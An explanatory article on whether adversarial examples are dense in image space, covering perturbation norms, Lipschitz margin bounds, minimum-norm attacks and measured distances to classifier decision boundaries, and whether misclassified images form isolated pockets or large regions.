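# Are adversarial examples dense in image space?

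## What it would mean for adversarial examples to be dense

An adversarial example is an image with a small change deliberately chosen to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. The classifier is a program, today nearly always a deep neural network, that learns from labelled pictures to sort images into a fixed list of categories such as "school bus" or "ostrich". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare and yet lie close to virtually every ordinary image, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number on the number line.

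### Images as points

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. If each number runs from 0 to 1, the image is a point in a cube with 150,528 dimensions. Every other point in the cube is also an image, although a point picked at random looks like television static. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used research dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories, are 32 by 32 pixels, so their cube has 3,072 dimensions.

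For each point in the cube, a classifier computes one score per category and assigns the point to the category with the highest score. This divides the cube into decision regions. The region for "ostrich" contains every image the classifier labels "ostrich", whatever the image looks like to a person. Neighbouring regions meet at a category boundary, where the two top scores tie. An adversarial example lies just across such a boundary from an image that the classifier labels correctly.

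Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. A perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change a study allows in its chosen norm. For CIFAR-10, a common budget is 8/255 in L-infinity, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale that most image files use for brightness.

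The L2 and L-infinity norms are both rough measures of how visible a change is, and they can disagree badly about which changes are small. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, so the change has an L2 length of the square root of 3, about 1.73, and an L-infinity size of 1, the largest possible. Shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L-infinity size of only 8/255, but its L2 length is 443/255, or about 1.74, a limit that Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) worked out in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*. One glaring dot and a faint haze over the whole picture can therefore have nearly the same L2 length. L-infinity, as Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to that change repeated across the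 entire image.

Photographs from different categories are much farther apart than these budgets. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the smallest distance between two images from different categories is 3.61 in L2 and 0.27 in L-infinity. The usual L-infinity budget is about a ninth of that distance. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that the separation between categories in four image collections is three to seven times the usual budget, excluding a handful of very noisy images. A classifier could therefore, in principle, make no errors within the budget of any of these photographs, so if trained networks do make such errors, the cause is not that photographs from different categories are too close together.

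### The rational-numbers claim

Szegedy and colleagues found that their networks did well on new photographs, yet for every image they tried, a search found a near-copy that the network got wrong. Their "possible explanation" was that the set of such near-copies has "extremely low probability", so a test set rarely or never includes one, yet is "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies near virtually every test image. They offered this explanation in a closing discussion, without a proof, and admitted that they had no deep understanding of how often these images occur.

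In mathematics, a set is dense in a space if every ball around every point, however small, contains a member of the set. A random sample can still have zero probability of landing in a dense set. For example, fractions are dense in the number line, but they take up no length, so the probability that a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is a fraction is zero.

Tanay and Griffin illustrated dense adversarial examples with a toy classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It gives the right answer for every irrational number and the wrong answer for every rational one. It scores 100 per cent on randomly drawn test numbers, because all of them are irrational, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to each one. The example shows that the claim that adversarial examples are dense is coherent, but it also makes the claim look odd. Tanay and Griffin asked why training would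 ever produce such a rule, and Galloway and colleagues thought it would be unusual for a network to learn one.

### Why the claim cannot hold literally

If a network's scores are continuous, it can't make errors arbitrarily close to an image that it classifies correctly with a clear winning score, unless the true category changes nearby. The scores change gradually, even though the answer jumps at a boundary. Suppose that on some image the winning score leads every other by at least m, and that the difference between any two scores changes by at most L per unit of distance. At a distance d from the image, the lead is still at least m − Ld, which is positive when d is less than m/L. The answer can't change within that radius, so if the classifier was right about the image and the true category stays the same, there are no errors there. For example, a lead of 10 and an L of 20 guarantee a radius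 of 0.5. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proved a sharper version, in which L only has to hold near the image.

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite one. Adversarial examples still can't be literally dense for networks with attention layers, because continuity alone preserves a strict lead under a sufficiently small change, though it gives no formula for how small. Image files also rule out literal density because they store a finite number of brightness levels. Two different 8-bit images always differ by at least 1/255 in some value, so they can't be arbitrarily close.

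This guarantee can be very weak, because L can be enormous. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds for the eight main layers of AlexNet, an influential photograph classifier from 2012, and got values between 2.75 and 11, whose product is roughly 790,000. With that constant, a lead of 10 guarantees a radius of only about a hundred-thousandth, far below a single brightness step in a single pixel. They noted that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out. The margin argument therefore rules out errors arbitrarily close to a correctly classified image, but leaves open the question people care about, which is whether a change too small to see can cause an error.

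### Dense at a radius

Under a weaker definition that fits the case better, adversarial examples are *dense at radius epsilon* if nearly every image of a stated kind has one within distance epsilon. This means that the adversarial risk, a standard quantity, is close to 1. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) defines adversarial risk as the probability that an image drawn from the relevant distribution has an adversarial example within epsilon. The paper also lists three ways to define an error: the classifier's answer on the altered image differs from its answer on the original, from the original's true category, or from the altered image's true category. The three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to alter what the picture shows.

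Any claim that adversarial examples are dense has to specify the radius epsilon. If epsilon is large enough to span the cube, every classifier with two or more non-empty decision regions has "dense" errors, but most of these are images that really do show something else.

Even with a radius attached, the word "dense" covers four questions that can have quite different answers. Two of them are how many images have an error nearby, as a share of the total, and how near that error is. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) named these separately in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. Adversarial frequency is the share of images with an error within epsilon. Adversarial severity is the average distance to the nearest error among those images, so a smaller value is worse. One network might have errors near almost all its images but only just within epsilon, while another might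 be safe on most images and fail on a few at a tiny distance. Density is about frequency, which Bastani and colleagues regarded as usually the more important of the two.

It also matters which wrong categories are nearby. An untargeted attack looks for a change that produces any wrong category, which may be easy if the classifier confuses two similar breeds of terrier. A targeted attack has to produce one category chosen beforehand. The rational-numbers picture doesn't illustrate this difference, because its toy classifier has only two categories. Szegedy and colleagues ran a targeted search, looking for the closest image that the network would assign to a label of their choice. The strongest density claim now in circulation is also targeted. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) starts from the premise that in standard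 networks any image lies close to every other category.

Density could also mean volume, the share of the space around an image that errors occupy. One way to measure it is to draw random changes and count how often the answer flips, as the statistical measure in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) does. The result can differ greatly from the share of images with an error nearby. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested ResNet50, a standard network, on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. Their attack found an adversarial example for 94.2 per cent of the images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these vulnerable images, up to ten times as long as the adversarial one. At least one random change caused an error for only 2.5 per cent of them. This is consistent with errors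 being small and rare, but also with a very large region of errors that begins just past a nearly flat boundary, because random steps would mostly miss either one.

### Which images the claim is about

"Nearly every image" can mean nearly every photograph or nearly every point in the cube, and a claim about one implies little about the other. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of a single category vary along only about 20 dimensions, in cubes with 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions. Photographs are a tiny fraction of the possible pixel arrays, and almost all the rest look like static.

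Some of the most general theorems concern the whole cube of possible pixel arrays. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved that for any way of dividing the cube into categories, small changes can move nearly all the members of every category but one into a different category. The theorem holds however the classifier works. But it allows a tiny fraction of exceptions, which could include every photograph ever taken, since photographs fill only a tiny fraction of the cube. "Error" is also hard to interpret for arrays that look like static, because they have no correct label. Tests on photographs are limited too, since a test on a thousand pictures of animals leaves most of the cube unexamined.

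### How an attack searches

There are too many images within a budget to check one by one, so researchers search for adversarial examples with a procedure called an attack. In a white-box attack, the researcher has full access to the network's internals. The usual method starts with a loss function, which is high when the network's scores fit the correct category badly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each of the 150,528 pixel values, the direction and rate at which a small adjustment would raise the loss. The attack moves all the values slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back within the budget and the 0-to-1 range if necessary, then repeats the process with a new gradient, often for dozens or hundreds of steps. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for a chosen category. Szegedy and colleagues used a variant that also penalised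 the length of the change, to make it as short as possible. They could only approximate the shortest change because a network's loss surface has many dips and ridges.

A successful attack proves that an image has an adversarial example, and anyone can check the result by running the altered image through the classifier and measuring how far it is from the original. That distance is only an upper bound, because a nearer error may exist. A failed attack means either that the classifier is robust or that the attack is too weak, as Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They devised a test to tell which. They kept most of a network intact but retrained its final stage so that an adversarial example was certain to exist within the allowed distance of each image tested. They then ran the attack that the network's designers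 had used, to see whether it would find them. For 11 of 13 published defences (methods meant to make networks resist attack), the original evaluation failed this test.

Attacks commonly fail because of gradient masking, in which the loss surface is so flat or jagged that its gradients no longer point towards the errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns evaluators that the errors still exist when an attack fails this way. Such failures affect the field's standard measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which the attacks tried find no adversarial example within the budget. Salvatore and colleagues note that the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true one. The measured figure can be much too high. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues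 (2024) used a better search to cut the measured robust accuracy of one defence on CIFAR-10 from 62 to 11 per cent at 8/255.

Attacks can therefore show that errors are dense at some radius, but they cannot rule it out. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) raises the possibility that errors exist but are too hard to compute. Showing that an image has no error nearby requires a proof, such as the m/L bound with an L that is known and small enough to be useful. Exact checking is possible in principle, but Brau and colleagues describe the problem as NP-complete for common networks, which makes it impractical for large ones.

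## How close the nearest category boundary lies to real images

Whether errors are dense at a given radius depends on the length of the shortest change to each image that alters the classifier's answer. The lengths for a whole test set give the share of images with an error within any radius. Researchers estimate them with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the shortest such change instead of searching within a fixed radius. Random probing would take less computation, but the test by Sutton and colleagues showed that it misses most nearby errors.

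### The 2013 search

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem of finding the shortest change r to an image x that makes the network assign x + r to a chosen wrong category, while keeping every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1. The condition on pixel values is a "box constraint" because it keeps the altered image inside the cube.

The problem is hard to solve directly because the network's answer changes only at the boundary, so a search can't tell whether it is getting closer. They therefore minimised c times the length of the change r, plus the loss for the chosen category. A large c keeps the change short but may stop it from reaching the category, while a small c reaches it with a longer change than necessary, so they also searched over c. This method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, but for a network it gives only an approximation.

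The search nevertheless succeeded every time, on networks that included AlexNet and several small classifiers for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. The paper reports the size of each change as a "distortion", which is the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. The average for 64 randomly chosen AlexNet examples was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. With 150,528 values per image, the L2 length is 0.0065 × √150,528, or about 2.5.

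On the digits, the average distortion ranged from 0.058 to 0.14 across six models. Multiplying by 28, the square root of the 784 pixels in each image, gives L2 lengths of 1.6 to 3.9. The largest distortion came from a linear classifier with a very heavy penalty on its weights, which misclassified 20 per cent of test digits.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) points out that Szegedy and colleagues did not derive a threshold for how small a distortion has to be. One yardstick is the distance between real images. The two closest MNIST digits from different categories are 3.03 apart in L2, according to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, so a change of 3.9 is not small for a digit.

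### Better searches, shorter distances

DeepFool, an attack from 2016, estimates the distance to each category boundary by treating the network's scores as linear near the image, which makes the boundaries flat. The distance to a flat boundary is the winning category's score minus the rival's, divided by the rate at which that difference shrinks as the image moves straight towards the boundary. DeepFool computes this distance for every rival category, steps to the nearest boundary and repeats from the new point until the network's classification changes, usually within four rounds.

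Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, showed that DeepFool tends to overshoot. The shortest change must end exactly on the boundary and meet it at a right angle, since otherwise a point slightly to one side would be closer. DeepFool's changes satisfy neither condition. On ResNet-18, a mid-sized standard network, many of them still crossed the boundary after being cut to just over 90 per cent of their length. The cosine of the angle between the change and the perpendicular, which should be 1, averaged 0.14. The paper's own attack runs DeepFool until it crosses a boundary, turns the change towards the perpendicular at that point and starts again. This raised the cosine to 0.72.

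Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the 2013 idea of minimising a weighted sum but used a different loss. It compares the network's raw scores and stops falling once the chosen category has the highest score, so it doesn't push the search further past the boundary. They also rewrote each pixel value as a smooth function that stays between 0 and 1, tried 20 values of the weight c, and took up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. On digits with a randomly chosen target category, changing only the loss, from the cross-entropy common in earlier attacks to the one they adopted, reduced the average L2 length from 4.35 to 3.47.

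Later attacks mostly find shorter changes with far less computation. The table gives the median L2 distances that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured on three networks trained without any robustness method. DDN and ALMA are two other minimum-norm attacks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them through attention layers.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 |
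|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between two photographs from different categories is 3.61. The best estimate of the distance from a real image to the nearest category boundary is about a fortieth of that. The transformer classifies 98.55 per cent of clean test images correctly, but its boundaries are hardly any farther from real images than those of the older convolutional design.

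The 2013 figure of 2.5 is a mean for a different network, from a weaker search that aimed at a chosen category. The newer figure of 0.09 is a median for whichever wrong category is nearest. The drop between them therefore doesn't show that networks have become 28 times more fragile.

A distance of 0.09 is also almost too short for an ordinary image file to represent. With brightness steps of 1/255, a change of that length can alter at most about 530 of the 150,528 values, by one step each. These distances therefore describe the network as a mathematical function more than its behavior on image files. Still, rounding rarely prevents an attack. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images to valid brightness levels and, where rounding had undone an attack, restored it by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which never failed. In an extreme case, they fooled Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier,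 by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Such a change moves no value by more than 1/255, but its L2 length can reach about 2.0 at that network's input size.

### How far off the estimates could be

All these distances are upper bounds, and a better search might shorten them. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of attack matters. They ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 passes through the network, and kept the shortest change any of them found for each image. They scored each attack by how closely its curve of robust accuracy against the size of change allowed matched the curve from these shortest changes, with 100 per cent for a perfect match.

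No attack scored 100 per cent. For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, averaged over one undefended network and four defended ones, DDN scored highest, at 92.9 per cent, and a widely used version of DeepFool scored 40.6 per cent. Two implementations of the same attack, APGD, scored 95.9 and 36.2 per cent on ImageNet, apparently because they used different loss functions. The pooled result is the best available estimate, but it is only an upper bound on the distance, since every attack in the pool could miss the same nearby error.

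Agreement between different attacks is some evidence that their measured distances are accurate, since attacks that missed the nearest boundary would probably miss it by different amounts. In the SuperDeepFool comparison, six attacks on an ordinary digit classifier gave median distances between 1.34 and 1.37. On a digit network trained to be verifiably robust, the medians ranged from 1.26 to 5.31, so a single attack could have overestimated the distance by a factor of four.

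Exact verification can determine the distance to the nearest error for small networks. In a network built from ReLU units, the most common kind, each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, every score is a linear function of the image, which makes finding the nearest error manageable. A solver works through the possible patterns, ruling out whole groups at a time, until it finds an error within a given radius or proves there is none. Repeating this at different radii tightens the upper and lower bounds on the minimum distance, which also shows how far an attack overshot it. But the number of patterns can double with every added unit, so the method doesn't scale to networks like ResNet-50.

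For the density question, the uncertainty is mostly harmless, since an overestimated distance only means that the errors are even closer than reported.

### How the distance varies between images

A claim about "nearly every image" depends on the tail of the distribution of distances, which a median doesn't describe. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) gives the spread for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The researchers searched for the nearest boundary around each of 100 correctly classified test images, ten per category. They reported robust accuracy of 51.43 per cent at an L2 budget of 0.1, 1.91 per cent at 0.25 and zero at 0.5, after multiplying by the network's 95.25 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. Without that scaling, 54 of the 100 images had no boundary found within 0.1, two had none within 0.25, and all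 had one within 0.5.

The nearest error is between 0.1 and 0.25 away for about half the images, and closer for almost all the others. Every image tested had an error within a radius of 0.5, about a seventh of the smallest distance between categories, so errors were dense in that sense. The sample had only 100 images, so as many as 3 per cent of all images could be resistant even though none in the sample were. Other measurements support the result, however. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report zero robust accuracy at the same L2 radius for another ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which has 94.7 per cent accuracy on clean images. Salvatore and colleagues report zero for a similar network at 8/255 in L-infinity.

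DeepFool's formula suggests that the images farthest from a boundary should be those where the winning score has a large lead that changes slowly as the image changes. An image classified with high confidence can still be close to a boundary if small changes to the image shrink that lead quickly. Carlini and Wagner count the distance to an error as zero for images the network already gets wrong.

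The kind of image affects this distance more than anything that varies within CIFAR-10. The median is 1.34 for handwritten digits, nearly fifteen times the 0.09 for CIFAR-10 photographs, even though a digit has only about a quarter as many pixel values. The digit median is also nearly half the distance between the closest digits from different categories, while the photograph median is a fortieth of the equivalent distance. It is therefore fair to say that errors lie right next to every image for ordinary photograph classifiers, but not for digit classifiers.

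Ordinary design choices shift the distances a little. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. The median L2 distance was 0.21 with max-pooling and 0.16 without it. At an L-infinity budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 17.2 per cent with pooling and 1.1 per cent without. At the usual budget of 8/255 it was zero for both, so a study that tested only that budget would have missed the difference.

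The distance to the boundary may also depend on training time. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, studied delayed robustness, in which ordinary training makes a network harder to attack long after its test accuracy has levelled off. They link it to a handful of internal values that grow far larger than the rest. In a small vision transformer, 39.84 per cent of predictions survived their attack. Setting the four largest of these values to zero cut that to 21.88 per cent, while zeroing four random ones left it at 38.75 per cent. The transformer was only 71.88 per cent accurate on clean images, so it is hard to compare with the networks above. Still, the result suggests that no single distance applies to every network trained without a robustness method. Robustness training moves the boundary much farther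 away.

Image-text models are harder to place on this scale. CLIP, the best known, learns to match pictures with captions, and it can classify an image by picking the category description that fits best. Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adversarial examples also fool CLIP, so its much broader training did not remove the problem, but we can't infer from this how the size of the shortest adversarial change varies across images.

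### Reaching a chosen category

The previous part covered the distance to the nearest wrong category, whichever it was. For ordinary networks, that category is one of a fairly small set. Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong categories turned up near each CIFAR-10 image across 50 perpendicular directions. The mix was least varied for cars and frogs and most varied for trucks and ships. If the nearest errors are concentrated in a few categories, a category chosen in advance should usually be farther away than the nearest one.

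For photographs, the boundary of a chosen wrong category is not much farther away than the nearest boundary of any category. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the targeted version of SuperDeepFool reached the chosen category 98.2 per cent of the time, with a median L2 change of 0.22, compared with 0.11 for the untargeted version. The targeted version of DDN succeeded every time, with a median of 0.25. Targeting a specific category therefore roughly doubles the distance, but the doubled distance is still only about a sixteenth of the gap between the closest photographs from different categories.

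Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 digit images, targeting every wrong category in turn, and succeeded every time. The average L2 length of the change was 1.94 for the easiest category, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. They report that almost all the altered digits looked the same as the originals. But 6.03 is twice the distance between the closest real digits from different categories, so every category is near a given digit only in a loose sense.

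*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) counted how many gradient steps it took to move a real image to the boundary of a randomly chosen category, and the median over 1,000 images was very low. This suggests that the route to an arbitrary category is usually short and easy to find, although a step count is not a distance. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) found that altering a single pixel could move a fair number of small photographs into two, three or four different categories, but it limited only the number of pixels changed, not the size of the change.

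Some categories are harder to produce than others. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), patterns designed on CLIP and added to images for a different network produced the answer "bicycle" 95.3 per cent of the time but "road" only 14.6 per cent. The paper attributes this to some categories depending on features such as colour or coarse shading, which a faint pattern can't easily imitate. A single pattern also had to work on many images and carry over to another network, which is much harder than finding the shortest change for one image on a network whose internals are known. The low figure for "road" therefore does not show that roads are far away in image space.

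## Whether misclassified images form isolated pockets or large regions

The distance to the nearest error doesn't show how much space the errors take up. A misclassified image 0.09 away from a photograph could be in an isolated pocket surrounded by correctly classified images, or on the near edge of a region that extends across image space. A minimum-norm attack gives the same result in both cases because it stops at the boundary.

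### The two pictures

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds, which fits their comparison to the rational numbers.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected the comparison in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that errors fill broad, connected regions because networks respond almost linearly to small changes. If so, any change that points at least partly along the gradient of the loss causes an error once it is long enough, and its exact endpoint hardly matters. To illustrate this, they added one fixed pattern to a handwritten 4 at many strengths. The network read the digit correctly only near the original, and its wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of strength. This shows that the errors are connected along one line through one image, but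 not how wide the region is in other directions.

Tanay and Griffin, who doubted that training would produce errors distributed like the rational numbers, showed how errors could be close to every photograph without forming pockets. Photographs occupy a thin sheet within the cube. A boundary, even a flat one, can cross the sheet in the right place, so that the classifier is accurate on photographs, but tilt so that it lies close to the sheet. Every photograph then has an error a short distance off the sheet, at the edge of a large misclassified region.

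Galloway and colleagues based their objection on a different kind of error. They started from random noise and took 100 small gradient steps towards each category in turn, and ordinary networks classified the results as digits or CIFAR-10 objects with full confidence. They argued that errors like these lie almost everywhere in the parts of the cube that contain no training images. But these images are far from any photograph, so they are little help in working out the shape of the errors near photographs.

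### Probing around an adversarial example

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added random noise to adversarial images to test whether they are isolated points, in which case even faint noise would change their classification. They made 125 adversarial images for OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier, and 125 for each of two digit classifiers. The variance of the noise ranged from a thirty-second of the variance of the adversarial change to 32 times as much, with 100 random draws at each level. Moving all the adversarial images out of the wrong category took noise considerably stronger than the adversarial change, especially for OverFeat. The original photographs were even more stable under noise.

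This rules out isolated points but is a weak test of how deep the regions are. OverFeat takes 146,523 pixel values, and random noise is spread across all of them, so noise as long as the adversarial change typically moves the image towards or away from a flat boundary by only 1/383 of that length. An adversarial image that overshot the boundary by 1 per cent of the change would therefore stay misclassified for almost every noise sample. A flat boundary would also explain why the original images were more stable, since they are the full length of the change away from it.

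In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the width of misclassified regions by counting how many mutually perpendicular changes of a fixed length each cause an error. If the boundary is flat and each change is k times as long as the distance to it, at most k² perpendicular changes can reach it, so changes three times as long as the distance allow up to nine. Each change must have at least 1/k of its length along the shortest route to the boundary, and the squares of these fractions can't add up to more than 1.

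On a fully connected digit network, with an L2 budget of 5, researchers found 44 directions that caused misclassification for the average image and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. Random mixtures of these directions, scaled to the same length, caused errors 99 per cent of the time, so the images between the directions are mostly misclassified too. A convolutional digit network had only 15 such directions, and mixtures of them caused errors 80 per cent of the time.

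These regions are wide, but a perturbation budget of 5 is large for digit images, since the closest two from different categories are only 3.03 apart. The count of 44 also depends on the budget, so it isn't a fixed dimension of the region. With a flat boundary, halving the budget would reduce the count to 11.

*PubDef* (2023) also looked for shared directions, using 264 adversarial versions of a CIFAR-10 image that were made on several networks. In plots for three images, the changes made on robustly trained networks showed some sign of lying in a low-dimensional space.

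### Why random noise misses a large region

Random noise can miss errors even when they fill everything on one side of a boundary. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance 1 from an image, everything beyond it is an error, and we add random noise of total length 10. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. In 150,528 dimensions, that part has a standard deviation of 10/√150,528, or about 0.026. The boundary is therefore about 39 standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it is less than one in 10^328. In three dimensions, noise of the same length would cross it 45 per cent of the time.

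Sutton and colleagues proved that if a random change is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R around the image, the chance that it crosses a flat boundary at distance d is at most ½(1 − d²/R²)^(n/2), where n is the number of dimensions. For any fixed ratio of d to R, this bound shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Their experiments show the same broad pattern. They tested 2,000 random changes per image on ImageNet classifiers and on small networks trained to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 categories. For the median CIFAR-10 pair, at least one random change succeeded on 0.17 per cent of images when the changes were up to twice as long as the adversarial one. The figure rose to 2.57 per cent at five times the length and 40.57 per cent at ten times. On ImageNet photographs, which have about 49 times as many pixel values, the figure at ten times the length was only 2.5 per cent for ResNet50 and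 1.4 per cent for VGG19, another standard network.

But even these low rates are far higher than flat boundaries at the measured distances would produce. For one in 2,000 changes to cross a flat boundary on ImageNet, the boundary would have to be about twelve times closer than the attack's estimate. Part of this gap probably arises because the attack moved each image along a single gradient direction, which tends to overestimate the distance. Curved boundaries could explain the rest.

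### From errors under noise to distance

The same calculation works in reverse: the share of noisy copies that a classifier gets wrong implies a distance to the boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to ask whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close. They used Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. For a flat boundary,

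d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where μ is the error rate under noise and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33σ away. With σ = 0.1, that is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, so a 1 per cent error rate at that distance implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer.

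Ford and colleagues compared this formula with trained networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1 per cent error rate and used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction for most images. The main exception was an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

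They also plotted two-dimensional slices through image space, each containing a photograph, an error found by noise and an error found by an attack. In one slice, a photograph of a panda was misclassified as a "miniature poodle" 0.1 per cent of the time when noise with σ = 0.08 was added. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 from the photograph to the poodle boundary, and the attack found a poodle error at a distance of 0.189. Both errors belonged to one connected region with a nearly straight edge.

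The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality lets us use such measurements to test whether errors form isolated pockets or large regions. If a share μ < ½ of noisy copies are errors, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever shape the errors form. If the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, the median distance to an error equals this limit. Many scattered pockets with the same total volume would usually be much closer to a typical noisy copy.

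In the five networks that Ford and colleagues tested, the measured distances to the nearest error were close to the maximum the theorem allows, which favours large regions over isolated pockets. But attacks can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter. The theorem also applies to noisy copies of photographs rather than clean ones.

If noise and attacks lead to the same misclassified regions, training on noisy images should also move adversarial examples farther from the original images. The evidence is mixed. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement in robustness, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with random noise of the same L-infinity size as their attack. The attack still caused errors on 86.2 per cent of digits, compared with 89.4 per cent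 without noise training.

The formula suggests why training with noise achieves so little. Cutting the error rate under noise from 1 per cent to one in a million moves a flat boundary only from 2.33σ to 4.75σ from the image, and real networks have far higher error rates than one in a million. A network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of σ up to 0.15 was 99.9 per cent accurate on noisy training images but only 77.5 per cent on noisy test images.

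### Small volume without pockets

Sutton and colleagues built a simple model in which almost every image has errors nearby, but a random search almost never finds them. Two categories each fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the centres of the balls are a short distance 2d apart. The classifier is a flat boundary halfway between the centres. The balls overlap heavily, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Nearly every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary, about d away from it.

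With d = 0.05, 150,528 dimensions and points spread evenly through each ball, their theorems give these results:

- The classifier gets a random point wrong with a probability below 10^−82.
- The probability that a random point has no error within 0.1 is also below 10^−82.
- A random change of length up to 0.1 causes an error with a probability below 10^−67.

In this model, the gradient points straight at the boundary, so an attack that follows it easily finds an error, while random search almost never would. The errors occupy a tiny fraction of the volume around each point, yet they form a half-space. A very low probability of hitting an error at random is therefore not evidence that errors form isolated pockets.

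This result depends on the gap between the categories. In a second model, each category fills half a ball, with the flat faces towards each other. If the faces touch, many points lie so close to the boundary that the chance of a random change causing an error stays fixed however many dimensions there are. With a gap of fixed width, the chance again falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Sutton and colleagues extended their main results to curved boundaries and other distributions of images, but the bounds then depend on how far the boundary bends and how the images are spread around it. Photographs vary along far fewer dimensions than points in a full ball, so the figures above don't apply to real classifiers.

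Simple random sampling is inadequate for measuring such small volumes in a real network. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts a method for estimating the probability of rare events. The method starts with random images in a ball and keeps those closest to an error, measured by how far the best wrong category's score is below the correct one's. It copies these images, moves the copies around at random without letting them fall below the threshold set by that selection, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches an actual error. If each round keeps a tenth of the images and errors appear after twelve rounds, errors occupy about one trillionth of the ball. This estimate gives only their total volume, so it doesn't show whether they form scattered pockets or the edge of one large region.

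### Changes that work on other networks

Image changes designed to cause errors in one network often cause errors in another, which is called transfer. This is evidence against tiny, isolated pockets, since there is no obvious reason for two networks to have them in the same places.

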